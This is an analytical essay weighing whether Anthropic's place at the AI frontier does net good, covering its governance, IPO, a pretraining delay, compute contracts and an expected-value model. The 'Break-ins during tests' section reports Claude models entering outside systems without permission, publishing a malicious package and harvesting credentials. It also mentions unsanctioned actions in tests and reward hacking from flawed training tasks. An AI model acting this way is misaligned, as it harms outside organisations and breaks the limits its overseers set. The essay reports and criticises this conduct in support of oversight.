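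The trust's influence will grow as the founders leave. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report published by KSL, explains that once most founders have left, their special share will disappear and the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make a hostile takeover harder. Mowshowitz expects this to happen well after the period that Anthropic thinks will be decisive. The founders will therefore probably have the last word during that period.

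As a result, outsiders would find it very hard to make Anthropic go faster than its founders want, and also hard to make it go slower. If the founders disagreed with the trust about whether a model was safe, the trust could change the board, and the founders could try to use their votes and their employees' loyalty to reverse the change. OpenAI's directors had more direct power over their chief executive when they fired him in 2023, but he returned within days, largely because the staff sided with him.

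Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. Ordinary shareholders together have 49.9 percent of the general vote, so they can't force the company to abandon a delay, but they can sell their shares. The company's value reached $2 trillion on the first day and has since settled at about $1.3 trillion, according to Scripps News, amid a wider fall in AI stocks. Each 1 percent change in the share price now raises or lowers the value of shareholders' stakes by about $13 billion in total, and many of those shareholders are employees.

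The seven founders are among the largest of these owners, with about 1.7 billion ordinary shares between them, according to the filing. Their votes keep investors from outvoting them, but a long delay would still cost them a great deal of money. They have accepted such costs before and may well do so again, but the structure doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

Anthropic's investor filing, as quoted by Tech Trenches, warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". It also warned that training pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind rivals. These warnings help a leader who wants to delay, since shareholders who bought after reading them can't easily claim that Anthropic misled them. However, companies routinely disclose any risk their lawyers identify, so the warnings don't show that Anthropic plans to accept these losses for the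 sake of safety.

Another part of the filing suggests that Anthropic would find it hard to hold back. Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", using AI to improve AI, and says the company claims it will lose to rivals if it fails. In November, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement, with no humans involved, "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". The two positions are compatible if humans stay involved, but the company has now told investors that its success depends on going a long way toward recursive self-improvement. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that the company also admits in the filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them.

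Anthropic could afford to delay for some months. It had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, by Mowshowitz's count, although it has also promised to pay for large amounts of computing power even if it goes unused. A delay as long as Amodei's extra year or two would be harder, because customers would have time to move to a rival's better models.

### Whether anyone can check

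Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the November delay. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining start, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough. One reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway, in which case the pause would hardly slow the company down.

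The blogger does believe that Anthropic delayed something, because the company had already told investors in October that it had delayed pretraining by "more than a month", and a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. In his view, Anthropic presented the same delay to investors as a warning and later to another audience as proof of its leadership on safety. He also points out that Anthropic released Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on time that autumn, so the delay didn't affect the products it was selling. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent on the morning of the announcement, though funds tracking an index that added the company that day also had to buy them.

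The rise in the share price suggests that investors didn't see the delay as a serious cost, so the delay is weaker evidence of what the lab would do in the future. A lab that accepts a six-week delay in November may not accept a six-month one when it is about to automate AI research and has much more to lose by waiting. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post thought that Amodei wouldn't fake a pause now, because he would lose people's trust for a very small gain, but might when superintelligence was only a few months away. A good reputation helps a company only while it still needs other people's trust, so its incentive to be honest is weakest when superintelligence is close.

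The 14-day rule is even harder to check because it allows safety work with the new model but forbids capabilities work, and the same research often serves both. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for instance, makes it safer and more useful. Tech Trenches complains that Anthropic has not promised to log which tasks use the new model during the two weeks, or to have anyone check them.

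Embedded evaluators could answer much of this. METR's team at Anthropic has roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors. With suitable records, it could check when pretraining began, compare that with earlier plans, and see which research projects used a new model in its first 14 days. Deciding whether a borderline project counted as capabilities work would take judgment, but METR could publish its criteria and report how many projects it was unsure how to classify. The hardest part would be estimating what Anthropic would have done without the delay, because a company can revise its plans before an evaluator arrives.

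Amodei himself wrote in September that Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball thinks this is the main reason to have outside evaluators. Amodei has also said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

In its first results from inside Anthropic, where it worked from 12 August to 29 October, METR reported that AI capabilities on well-specified tasks were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed around 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI. METR was able to publish this finding even though it was unwelcome for a company that calls for caution. But according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgment about what they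 can't see.

That may be enough for the November delay. Rivals and governments don't need to see Anthropic's training schedule if a trusted evaluator confirms that the company moved it. The same arrangement at OpenAI and Google would let each company see that the others were holding back. In the race models, one firm's stop can lead to another's only if firms can see this. By early December, OpenAI's evaluators had narrower access than METR had at Anthropic. Evaluators could also tell the public when a lab had decided not to stop, but their current agreements don't let them make it stop.

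## What it costs to stay at the frontier

A delay like Anthropic's gives up part of a lead for a few weeks, but most of the drawbacks of being at the frontier last all year, whether or not a lab ever delays anything. The lab may make its rivals move faster. It uses its own models to build stronger ones, signs contracts for computing power years in advance, and runs systems that can harm people outside the company. Anthropic has disclosed figures for the contracts and details of several break-ins. Acceleration is probably the largest drawback, but researchers can only infer it.

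### The lab that wouldn't push the frontier

Some early supporters thought Anthropic had found a way to keep acceleration low. The pseudonymous AI writer Gwern says he understood from a conversation with Amodei in late October 2022 that Anthropic would invest heavily in models at or near the frontier and use them for safety research, but would release only its second-best models and wait for another company to go first. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, had the same impression. A critic of the company says the same of Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX, which also invested early.

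Anthropic's first releases fitted this account. Gwern considered Claude 2 substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4. But in March 2024, a year after GPT-4 appeared, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and said it beat its competitors on most common tests. Later Claude models have often advanced the frontier as well.

When a forum user raised the matter with Anthropic employees, some replied that holding back had never been an explicit commitment and might have been a priority for a time. The user listed possible explanations, including that investors had read too much into loose remarks, that Amodei had changed his mind, or that he had deliberately misled them. He thought even honest miscommunication would be serious when a company was raising so much money to build something so dangerous.

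No written pledge has become public, so outsiders can't establish that Anthropic broke one. Several people remember the same policy, which makes a misunderstanding less likely. But Gwern gave his account only after Moskovitz's view was known, so their accounts aren't fully independent.

Whoever is right about the promise, the policy would have limited the holding cost, because Anthropic could have studied strong models in private while giving rivals less commercial reason to hurry. It would also have earned less. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.58 billion in 2025, according to Business Today, and it took in more than $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Better models can't explain all of that growth, but customers do notice quality. Mowshowitz links slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 to users' dislike of several Claude Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed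 people, though revenue still grew by about 45 percent that quarter.

### What rivals did next

The leading companies now overtake one another within weeks, and three of them had a claim to the best model, on one measure or another, between September and November 2026. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later, Freedom Bunker reports. Mowshowitz then judged Opus 5.5 clearly the best model available, at least until OpenAI's next release. By 18 November Google had claimed first place on an index of coding agents.

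This shows how close the race is, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic made the others faster. OpenAI must have finished GPT-6 Sol before Opus 5.5 went on sale. In 2024 it released GPT-4o ten weeks after Claude 3 Opus, but it had almost certainly started work on GPT-4o before Claude 3 Opus came out. A company can move up an announcement to spoil a rival's launch without speeding up its research.

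Better evidence would be a rival that started a training run early, raised its research budget or cut short its testing because of something Anthropic did. Executives discuss this only in general terms. At a conference in November, Sam Altman questioned whether OpenAI and Anthropic fully understood each other's safety practices and warned that the race could encourage excessive risk-taking, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). Amodei has also conceded that being ahead accelerates the field. His concession is more credible because it counts against his own strategy, while Altman has an interest in spreading the blame. Neither man estimated the effect in months.

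### Claude's share of the research

A frontier lab may also bring the critical period closer by automating its own work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. According to Scientific American, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's systems, up from a low single-digit percentage before early 2025. These are Anthropic's own figures, and the amount of code is a poor measure of research speed, because a model can write long programs that add little and people may still decide which experiments to run.

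The figure Calvin cites, that Claude "leads" 26 percent of Anthropic's AI development, comes closer to measuring research. It is the August figure from a September 2026 Anthropic post on measuring the pace of AI development, and the share had been under 1 percent in February. Humans supervise the work that Claude "leads," and Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

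With that method, the share will rise if newer models use a looser standard for what counts as leading, even if the work stays the same. Anthropic could test this by having people rate a random sample of the same tasks, or by having an old and a new model rate the same month's tasks.

Claude's share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds up research. If Claude did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go about 35 percent faster. METR found that Anthropic's pace had about doubled, mostly because of AI, which suggests a much larger effect. If both estimates are roughly right, Claude must also be speeding up much of the work that people still lead.

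METR measured Anthropic's pace, not the whole field's. Some of the gain may reach other companies, because Anthropic sells similar tools and rivals can copy how it uses them. But rivals are automating their own research too. Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). Anthropic may therefore have sped up a shared trend only slightly.

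Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, thinks the leader could do more to avoid this. In a post that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced in June, Howard proposed that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He accused Anthropic of choosing the opposite. Howard doesn't want to slow AI self-improvement, but argued that a company that does should start with its own model. His rule wouldn't stop progress altogether, since a follower using the best model could overtake the leader. The rule would then apply to the new leader. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a brief version of the same restraint.

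### Nine hundred billion dollars

Calvin's list also includes "$500 billion in compute" and an in-house team to design custom chips. The compute figure is close to the $518 billion that Anthropic expected to spend over a decade, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, a Reuters report on a confidential draft of the prospectus. The table shows the largest parts of that total, and a deal with the chipmaker AMD accounts for roughly another $20 billion.

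| Supplier | Amount | Can Anthropic get out? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | $161.2 billion | Only if one side defaults |
| Google | $111.1 billion | It must pay for any shortfall |
| Amazon | $110 billion | Only after a material breach by Amazon; otherwise it must pay for any shortfall |
| xAI | Up to $84.5 billion | Mostly, with 90 days' notice |
| Microsoft | $31.4 billion | Only after a material breach by Microsoft |

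Excluding xAI, the contracts in the table come to almost $414 billion, or 80 percent of the total. Anthropic would owe that money even if it stopped training frontier models. The Amazon contract runs until April 2036, according to Mint's *Explained*.

Later totals are higher. Anthropic redacted the overall figure in the version of its IPO filing published on 26 October, but IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* describes an outside estimate of up to $807 billion, which mixes firm commitments with possible spending. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that on 10 November the company disclosed $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These totals cover different periods and kinds of contract, so the difference between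 them doesn't show how much Anthropic added that autumn.

Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027. Even before salaries, that is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue, which is about $67 billion at its third-quarter pace. Anthropic can afford this for now because it has well over $100 billion in cash and its revenue is growing. But more than $450 billion falls due by 2030, and roughly the same again by 2045. In June 2026 Amodei thought very powerful AI was likely within another year or two of scaling, so Anthropic will still be paying for its place at the frontier long after the time when he expects it to matter most.

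Calvin gives no size or budget for the chip team. Designing a chip usually takes years, so the team makes most sense for a company that expects to buy computing power well into the future.

Most of Anthropic's computing budget pays for research. Less than a third of its $8.9 billion bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, which estimates that at least $5.9 billion went to training, research and internal use. The company says customers want more computing power than it has, so it is giving up sales for research. It doesn't disclose how much of the research is on safety, so these figures don't show how much of the spending speeds up AI and how much makes it safer.

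Anthropic's spending may also help its rivals. Google, Amazon and Microsoft sell it computing power while developing competing models, and xAI is a frontier developer too. Anthropic told investors that the interests of the three cloud companies "may not be fully aligned" with its own. The contract with Google alone is worth $111 billion, though it is unclear how much of the profit will reach the researchers who build Gemini.

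When chips are scarce, Anthropic's purchases mostly take capacity away from other buyers, so for a year or two they may hardly change the total amount of AI training. Over a decade, though, contracts as large as Anthropic's give suppliers a reason to build more factories and data centres, and the extra capacity will be available to everyone.

### Break-ins during tests

Some of the harm from staying at the frontier falls directly on outsiders. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, some of which dated back to April. Mythos 5 produced a malicious package for PyPI, a public library of Python software, and the package ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic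 later reported in its prospectus that four models had entered outside systems without permission. One of them used a stored password to gain administrator access, collected more credentials and changed system settings.

The mistaken internet connection that Anthropic blamed explains how the models got out, but a well-behaved model would have stopped when it reached a stranger's computer. Infobae reports that Amodei, in his September essay, also attributed incidents at Anthropic partly to imperfect filtering of broken training environments, which are practice tasks with faults in them. If a task is impossible to complete honestly, for example, training may reward a model for finding some other way to get a high score. Fixing the test environment's connection doesn't undo habits a model learned in training, and those habits remain when customers use the model.

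In late July the British government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the actions, according to Freedom Bunker, a site hostile to Amodei's proposals. We would need to know how many runs used each model to tell whether Mythos 5 behaves worse than its competitors.

The holding cost includes only the difference between a world with Anthropic and a world without it. If Anthropic left the frontier, its customers would use other companies' models, which can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the same month that Anthropic disclosed its break-ins. The extra harm from Anthropic's models may therefore be small or even negative. But the potential harm is growing. Amodei estimated that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, as badly aligned as OpenAI's, could take over much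 of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He made this forecast while arguing for a slowdown.

### Ordinary business

According to Zvi's summary, Amodei's reply to Calvin dismissed the chip team, the compute contracts, the 26 percent figure and the spending on automated research as ordinary business that predated his call to pace the frontier. Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it, so a lab that stopped signing contracts in 2026 might not be a frontier lab in 2028. Every competitor does much the same. If the race to the top depends on being at the frontier, the contracts are part of the safety strategy, and it makes little sense to support that strategy while condemning the purchases.

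The dates mostly support him. One exception may be a $3.4 billion agreement for gas-fired generators, which the Financial Times dated to late September, after his essay. Reuters couldn't verify the report, and the sum is tiny compared with the rest.

Amodei's reply deals better with the charge of hypocrisy than with cost. Ordinary conduct in a dangerous race still adds to the danger, and the cost of staying in the race has no fixed limit. Someone who buys an option on shares knows the price in advance, but Anthropic's price depends on what its rivals spend. If Google and OpenAI double their computing power, the argument that justified Anthropic's present contracts will justify doubling them. Some people already wonder whether the company is too cautious. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel discussed whether it was buying too little computing power for a company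 that expects powerful AI so soon.

In *Two Anthropics*, Dubach adds that the benefits may shrink as the lab competes harder. He argues that a lab has to compete in building the technology it calls dangerous to raise rivals' standards, but rivals have less reason to copy its practices once it threatens their revenue and contracts. He also finds the claim that Anthropic raises rivals' standards harder to falsify than it looks, since similar policies can arise independently. Amodei's experience with recruits suggests that competition can instead strengthen the incentive to copy, since a company losing staff to a strong competitor has more reason to match what attracts them. Both effects could be real, with rivals copying the practices that help them hire and ignoring those that would cost them sales.

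Anthropic could set its own limit. It could, for instance, promise to keep its training budget growing more slowly than its largest rival's, or name a date by which it would reconsider the whole strategy unless other labs had adopted certain safeguards. If it published a spending limit, rivals would know exactly how much they needed to spend to leave it behind, whereas a date for reconsidering would reveal much less.

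### The race without Anthropic

Estimating how much Anthropic speeds up AI requires guessing where its people and money would have gone if it had stayed out of the race. Its founders might have stayed at OpenAI, where several of them had led the work on GPT-3, and sped up that company's progress. The investors who put $141 billion into Anthropic might have backed other labs, or invested some of the money outside AI.

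The number of other contenders also matters. Early in 2025 Amodei told Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that one Chinese company had now joined them. With that many contenders, the race would stay close if one company left. But Alberto wrote in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, in September 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would struggle to catch up. If so, OpenAI without Anthropic would have had a comfortable lead and more freedom to slow down, though it might not have done so. Google's results in November suggest that Alberto dismissed the others too early.

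Anthropic's direct effect on the frontier is limited to roughly the size of its lead. If its best model is three months ahead of everyone else's and the company disappears, the best remaining model is about three months behind where the frontier was. If the leading labs are level, as they nearly were in November 2026, its disappearance barely moves the frontier that day. The indirect effect isn't limited in this way, because a rival that raises more money or hires more researchers every year in response to Anthropic could be much further along after five years, even if Anthropic was never more than a few months ahead.

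Better measurements of pace would help researchers check whether rivals sped up after Anthropic's launches. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models had improved and proposed that other labs do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text, so a lower figure means a better model. Researchers could do this check if several labs published comparable figures over several years. However, perplexity covers only the first stage of training, and much recent progress comes from later stages.

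Outsiders can't collect data on a lab's pace. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* argues that a satellite can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Embedded evaluators can see more. METR's work at Anthropic produced an estimate of that lab's pace, and the same work at OpenAI and Google would allow a comparison.

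Even then, cause would be hard to establish. New chips, published research and changes in investors' enthusiasm reach all the labs at about the same time, so the labs can speed up together without reacting to one another. Observing the other labs during a long pause by one of them would be most informative. Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining is the closest example so far, but it is probably too short for a rival to change its budget or plans. If OpenAI and Google keep the same pace through January, observers will learn little about what either would have done over several years without Anthropic.

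## Estimating the net value with numbers

Nobody has measured how much Anthropic has sped up the arrival of very powerful AI. A rough calculation can still show how large the later benefits must be to make up for a speedup of one month, or three. Published assessments of the company mostly compare the benefits and harms without numbers.

### Verdicts from insiders and a critic

*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) is one of the most careful assessments. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, had studied AI risk for about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, and was leaving to help design the character of Anthropic's models. He weighs actions that a frontier lab is well placed to take, such as sharing safety research on the strongest models, publishing examples of alarming behaviour and supporting regulation and pauses, against the harms of a faster race,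 less time to prepare and riskier releases. He judges Anthropic "net positive in expectation", meaning good on average across the possible outcomes, but gives no figures and is less sure than he would like to be.

He also imagines today's AI industry without Anthropic and thinks it would be worse, though he warns that this exercise can mislead. If Anthropic has drawn in safety researchers who would have been more useful spread across governments, nonprofits and other labs, the world without it would be better than it first seems.

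Carlsmith is wary of any case for Anthropic that depends on the company doing good at a heavy commercial cost. This caution matters most at the decisive moment, when a lab's best action would probably also be its most expensive. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thinks Anthropic might play a part in that.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the same grantmaker and joined Anthropic in 2025, made the general case earlier. In *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* (2023), he listed "successful-but-careful AI projects" among four kinds of useful work, and admitted that many of his readers assumed such projects did net harm. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he named three benefits that only a competitive frontier company can provide. It can develop safety measures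 cheap enough for rivals to adopt, make responsibility an advantage in hiring, and tell the world what powerful models can do.

His estimate of the downside is unusually low. If everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly, because others would take the investment and much of the talent. He would like progress to be slower, but thinks their staying away would be bad overall. He puts the odds of AI going well at roughly 50/50. His wife is a co-founder and the president of Anthropic, so he has a large financial stake in the answer.

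*Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that Anthropic's founders shortened the time available twice, by scaling up GPT models at OpenAI and then by starting a competitor, and that nothing else they did could compensate. The author gives their technical safety work almost no weight and openly describes the essay as a countercase, not a balanced analysis.

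Even if this critic is right about the past, leaving the frontier now wouldn't undo the months of acceleration that Anthropic's founders caused at OpenAI, so a decision today should count only future acceleration. It should also count only future benefits, so safety methods that rivals have already copied are not a reason to stay.

### A chain of probabilities

Let one point be a percentage point in the chance of catastrophe. The expected benefit of being able to act at a decisive moment is then:

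benefit = P(decisive moment) × P(lab still at the frontier) × P(lab willing and free to act) × P(action works) × risk reduced

Every number in the following calculation is illustrative:

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 points = 0.525 points

Each probability is the chance that a condition is met, given that the earlier ones have been. "Willing and free" means that the lab's leaders accept the cost and that nobody with power over them, such as a government, prevents the action. An action works if it gives researchers time to fix a problem or persuades others to stop.

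Ten points is a generous estimate of the risk reduction. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'*, Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at one in four, so a single successful action would remove two-fifths of the risk he estimates. The calculation also assumes that a failed action does no harm. If failure instead handed the lead to a less careful rival and added one point of risk, the expected benefit would fall to about 0.40. The calculations below leave out this possible harm, which favours the lab.

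A lab that gave up first place but stayed close behind would keep much of this benefit, but it couldn't hold back the frontier by pausing. Suppose it could achieve 60 percent as much as the leader, or 0.315 points. Leading would then add only 0.21 points. The 60 percent is a guess, because Amodei hasn't said how much weaker a follower's influence is.

Suppose also that competing for first place, instead of following, brings dangerous AI forward by three months, and that each lost month of preparation adds 0.2 points of risk. Leading then adds 0.6 points of risk and removes 0.21, a net increase of 0.39.

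### What would change the answer

The table shows how far each input would have to move, with all the others unchanged, for leading to break even.

| Input | Value used | Value needed |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive moment | 0.5 | 1.43 (impossible) |
| Chance the lab is still at the frontier | 0.7 | 2.0 (impossible) |
| Chance it is willing and free to act | 0.5 | 1.43 (impossible) |
| Chance the action works | 0.3 | 0.86 |
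| Risk reduced | 10 points | 28.6 points |
| Follower's share of the benefit | 60% | Below zero (impossible) |
| Acceleration from leading | 3 months | 1.05 months |
| Cost of each month | 0.2 points | 0.07 points |

On these figures, leading would not be worthwhile even if a decisive moment were certain to come or the lab were certain to act. To justify leading, the lab's action would have to remove more risk than Amodei thinks exists. Even if a follower could achieve nothing, leading would have a benefit of 0.525 points and a downside of 0.6.

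The assumed harm from leading is easier to change. Karnofsky's "slightly" applied to everyone who shares his worries, so one lab's choice between leading and following should have an even smaller effect. If leading brings dangerous AI forward by only a month, its benefits and harms roughly balance. A critic who thinks it does so by a year can argue against leading without disputing willingness or timing.

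The harm from losing a month before dangerous AI arrives is just as uncertain. In one case from the model of pauses discussed earlier, a twelve-month pause cut the chance of disaster from about 75 to 40 percent, or by a little less than half. The same proportional cut to Amodei's 25 percent would be almost one percentage point per month of pause. At that rate, leading would be worthwhile only if it brought dangerous AI forward by about a week or less.

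A defender can answer that losing a month in 2024 might do far less harm than losing one in the critical period. Losing three early months at 0.05 points each would subtract 0.15 points, less than the 0.21 gained by leading. This argument weakens as the critical period approaches, because a lab that is still speeding up the field by then is using up the months that matter most.

Small changes to several inputs also compound. If all four probabilities are a fifth higher than in the example, a difference few people would notice in any one of them, the benefit doubles to 1.09 points. Leading then adds 0.44, which still leaves its net value negative. If all four are a fifth lower, the benefit falls to about 0.22 and leading adds 0.09. A careful estimate should therefore give a range, and an advocate who reports only one total has probably picked it from several plausible ones.

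The chain also leaves out what a lab achieves without a decisive moment, such as getting rivals to copy its practices. In an earlier example, a leader had a 20 percent chance of shifting those practices and a close follower had 15 percent. If the shift would remove 8 points of risk, the leader's extra 5 percentage points are worth 0.4 points. Adding the earlier 0.21 brings the total to 0.61, just above the cost. With these numbers, most of the benefit of leading comes from influencing rivals' practices. However, the total counts the same gain twice if those copied practices are the reason an action at the decisive moment works.

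The lab can also leave the frontier entirely. Carlsmith thinks it may at some point be right for Anthropic to drop out of the race unilaterally and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. If a lab that did this kept a fifth of the leader's influence, or 0.105 points, following would add 0.21 points over leaving. Following would then be worthwhile if it brought dangerous AI forward by no more than about a month compared with leaving, so a lab that should give up first place might still do better to follow than to leave.

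### When average probabilities mislead

Multiplying the chance that a lab will act by the benefit of acting gives the right expected benefit only if the two are unrelated. In an AI race they are probably linked. A close race makes developers cut corners, so a successful delay would prevent more harm, but the lab's leaders are also less likely to choose a delay because the lab would lose its position. Under Anthropic's current scaling policy, for example, the company's promise to wait lapses when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

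Suppose that tight and loose races are equally likely:

| | Tight race | Loose race | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance the lab is willing and free to act | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Risk reduced if the action works | 18 points | 2 points | 10 points |

Multiplying the averages gives 0.5 × 10 = 5 points. Calculating each kind of race separately gives 4.5 points for the tight race and 1.5 for the loose one, for an average of 3. This lowers the benefit of the whole chain from 0.525 to 0.315 points, although none of the averages has changed.

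In the extreme case, action removes 20 points in a tight race and nothing in a loose one. Only the willingness to act in a tight race, 0.25, then matters, and the sum is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.25 × 0.3 × 10, or about 0.26 points. After subtracting what a follower could do, leading adds only about 0.11 points, less than a fifth of its downside.

The link can also help the lab. Karnofsky said that when a model's danger is unclear, his decision to pause would depend mostly on whether it would move governments or rivals. A lab that followed this approach would act more often in the cases where action works. If it identified those cases perfectly and was always willing to act in them, the benefit would double to 1.05 points and leading would add 0.42. No lab can judge politics that well, and Anthropic misjudged the Department of War in February, but the possibility of acting selectively means the simple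 product isn't always too high.

Anyone using the chain should therefore ask each question about the situation the earlier answers describe. For example, they should ask whether Anthropic's leaders would delay a model if OpenAI were two weeks behind, the next model would automate most of the company's research, and the evidence of danger were disputed. The question is too easy without those conditions.

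*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* recommends looking for the paths to success that require the fewest conditions, and its author thinks a strategy by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher called "Off Switch and Halt" does best on that measure. Comparing a lab's plan with quite different ones is useful, since the lab's four uncertain conditions leave only about a 5 percent chance of success in this estimate. But a short list of conditions can be harder to satisfy than a long one. An enforceable international halt may depend on a single agreement between the United States and China. If that agreement has a 3 percent chance, the lab's plan is the better choice unless the halt would remove much more risk.

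### Paying one year at a time

A lab can decide each year whether staying at the frontier for another year does more good than harm. If a decisive moment comes in a given year, the benefit of being at the frontier, using the earlier figures, is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.05 points, of which 0.42 come from leading. If leading for another year brings dangerous AI forward by one month, a loss of 0.2 points, it is worthwhile only when the chance of the moment coming that year is above about 48 percent (0.2 / 0.42).

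If the critical period has only a 10 percent chance of starting each year, the lab would wait ten years for it on average, giving up 2 points for a benefit of 0.42 points. Someone who expects the critical period in 2027 can therefore reasonably support keeping a lead now. Someone who expects it in the late 2030s should prefer that the lab follow closely and save its effort, as long as it could catch up later.

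The option also ends, and Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* gives three ways this could happen to an imaginary developer called Magma. Magma might automate both AI development and safety work, so that its human researchers are no longer needed. The leading developers might agree to a pause of, for example, more than four months. Or Magma might willingly let others overtake it. Once a lab reaches any of these points, the original reasons for spending resources on a lead no longer apply.

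Influence over a lab may run out sooner. In *AI Safety Has 12 Months Left*, written in 2026 soon after the break with the Department of War, the investor mhdempsey estimated that supporters of safety had about a year before stock-market listings and competition ended their chance to influence labs. He argued that safety staff have power only while they are scarce, and that voluntary commitments would have a "half-life measured in quarters" once companies answered to public shareholders.

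If Anthropic's willingness to act halved every year, it would fall from 0.5 to 0.125 in two years. The value of leading would fall in proportion, from 0.21 points to about 0.05. Anthropic's first weeks as a public company don't fit the forecast well, since the company announced new limits on its own research eleven days after listing. The founders also still control most of the votes, which mhdempsey's argument about shareholders omits.

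Supporters can update their estimate as they watch the lab behave. Suppose they start with a 50 percent chance that the lab would act at a decisive moment. Suppose also that when its tests go badly, a lab that would act accepts a delay that does it little harm 90 percent of the time, while a lab that wouldn't act does so 45 percent of the time, because the delay is good publicity. If the lab delays after bad tests, supporters should raise their estimate to 67 percent. If it doesn't, they should lower it to 15 percent.

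A delay that sacrifices little is therefore mild evidence that a lab is willing to slow down for safety, but failing to make even that delay is strong evidence that it isn't. A delay that sacrifices a lot is much stronger evidence of willingness. If an unwilling lab would make such a delay only 10 percent of the time, seeing one should raise supporters' estimate that the lab is willing to 90 percent. Holding back Mythos for four months is closer to a large sacrifice. The six-week pretraining delay looks closer to a small one, since Lifland estimates that it will put off dangerous capabilities by only days.

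Several events should make a lab or its supporters immediately reconsider whether leading is worthwhile. A rival may stay clearly ahead for two generations of models, leaving the lab with the drawbacks of trying to lead but not the lead itself. A government may take over the decision the lab hoped to influence. A new law may give outside evaluators so much access that a follower, or an outsider, can do nearly everything a leader can. With one month of acceleration, leading stops being worthwhile once a follower can achieve 62 percent as much as a leader, only slightly above the 60 percent in the example. The lab may also have a clear occasion to act and do nothing.

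The people deciding often have money at stake. Carlsmith told a reader that he expected to accept Anthropic shares for now, despite the conflict of interest. He intends to manage his finances so that he stays comfortable with leaving, and says he will leave if he concludes that joining was a mistake. An employee replied that equity hardly affected their own decisions. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them.

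### Conditions that could prove the strategy wrong

The argument from future influence can excuse almost any present conduct, because a lab that hasn't acted can always say the time to act hasn't come. Supporters can limit this by asking the lab to say in advance under what conditions it would act.

A useful condition for exercising the option names an event that outsiders can recognise, a deadline and an action. For example, a lab might promise that if a model hides its behaviour from monitoring in two independent tests, and researchers can't explain why within 30 days, the company will stop using it for research and report the result to governments. A condition like "if our models become too dangerous" isn't useful because the lab decides what counts as too dangerous. Even a clear condition may never be met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a pledge Anthropic made in June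 to slow down only if every rival did the same, so one unwilling competitor is enough to cancel it.

The lab should also review the strategy on fixed dates, perhaps every six months, even if nothing has gone wrong. It could publish its estimate for each link in the chain, with reasons, and explain any change since the last review. If it had said in January that losing first place would reduce its influence by 40 percent, and it lost first place in March, the July review could check whether officials and rivals gave it less attention afterward. The people who run the review should not own shares in the lab. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust would qualify.

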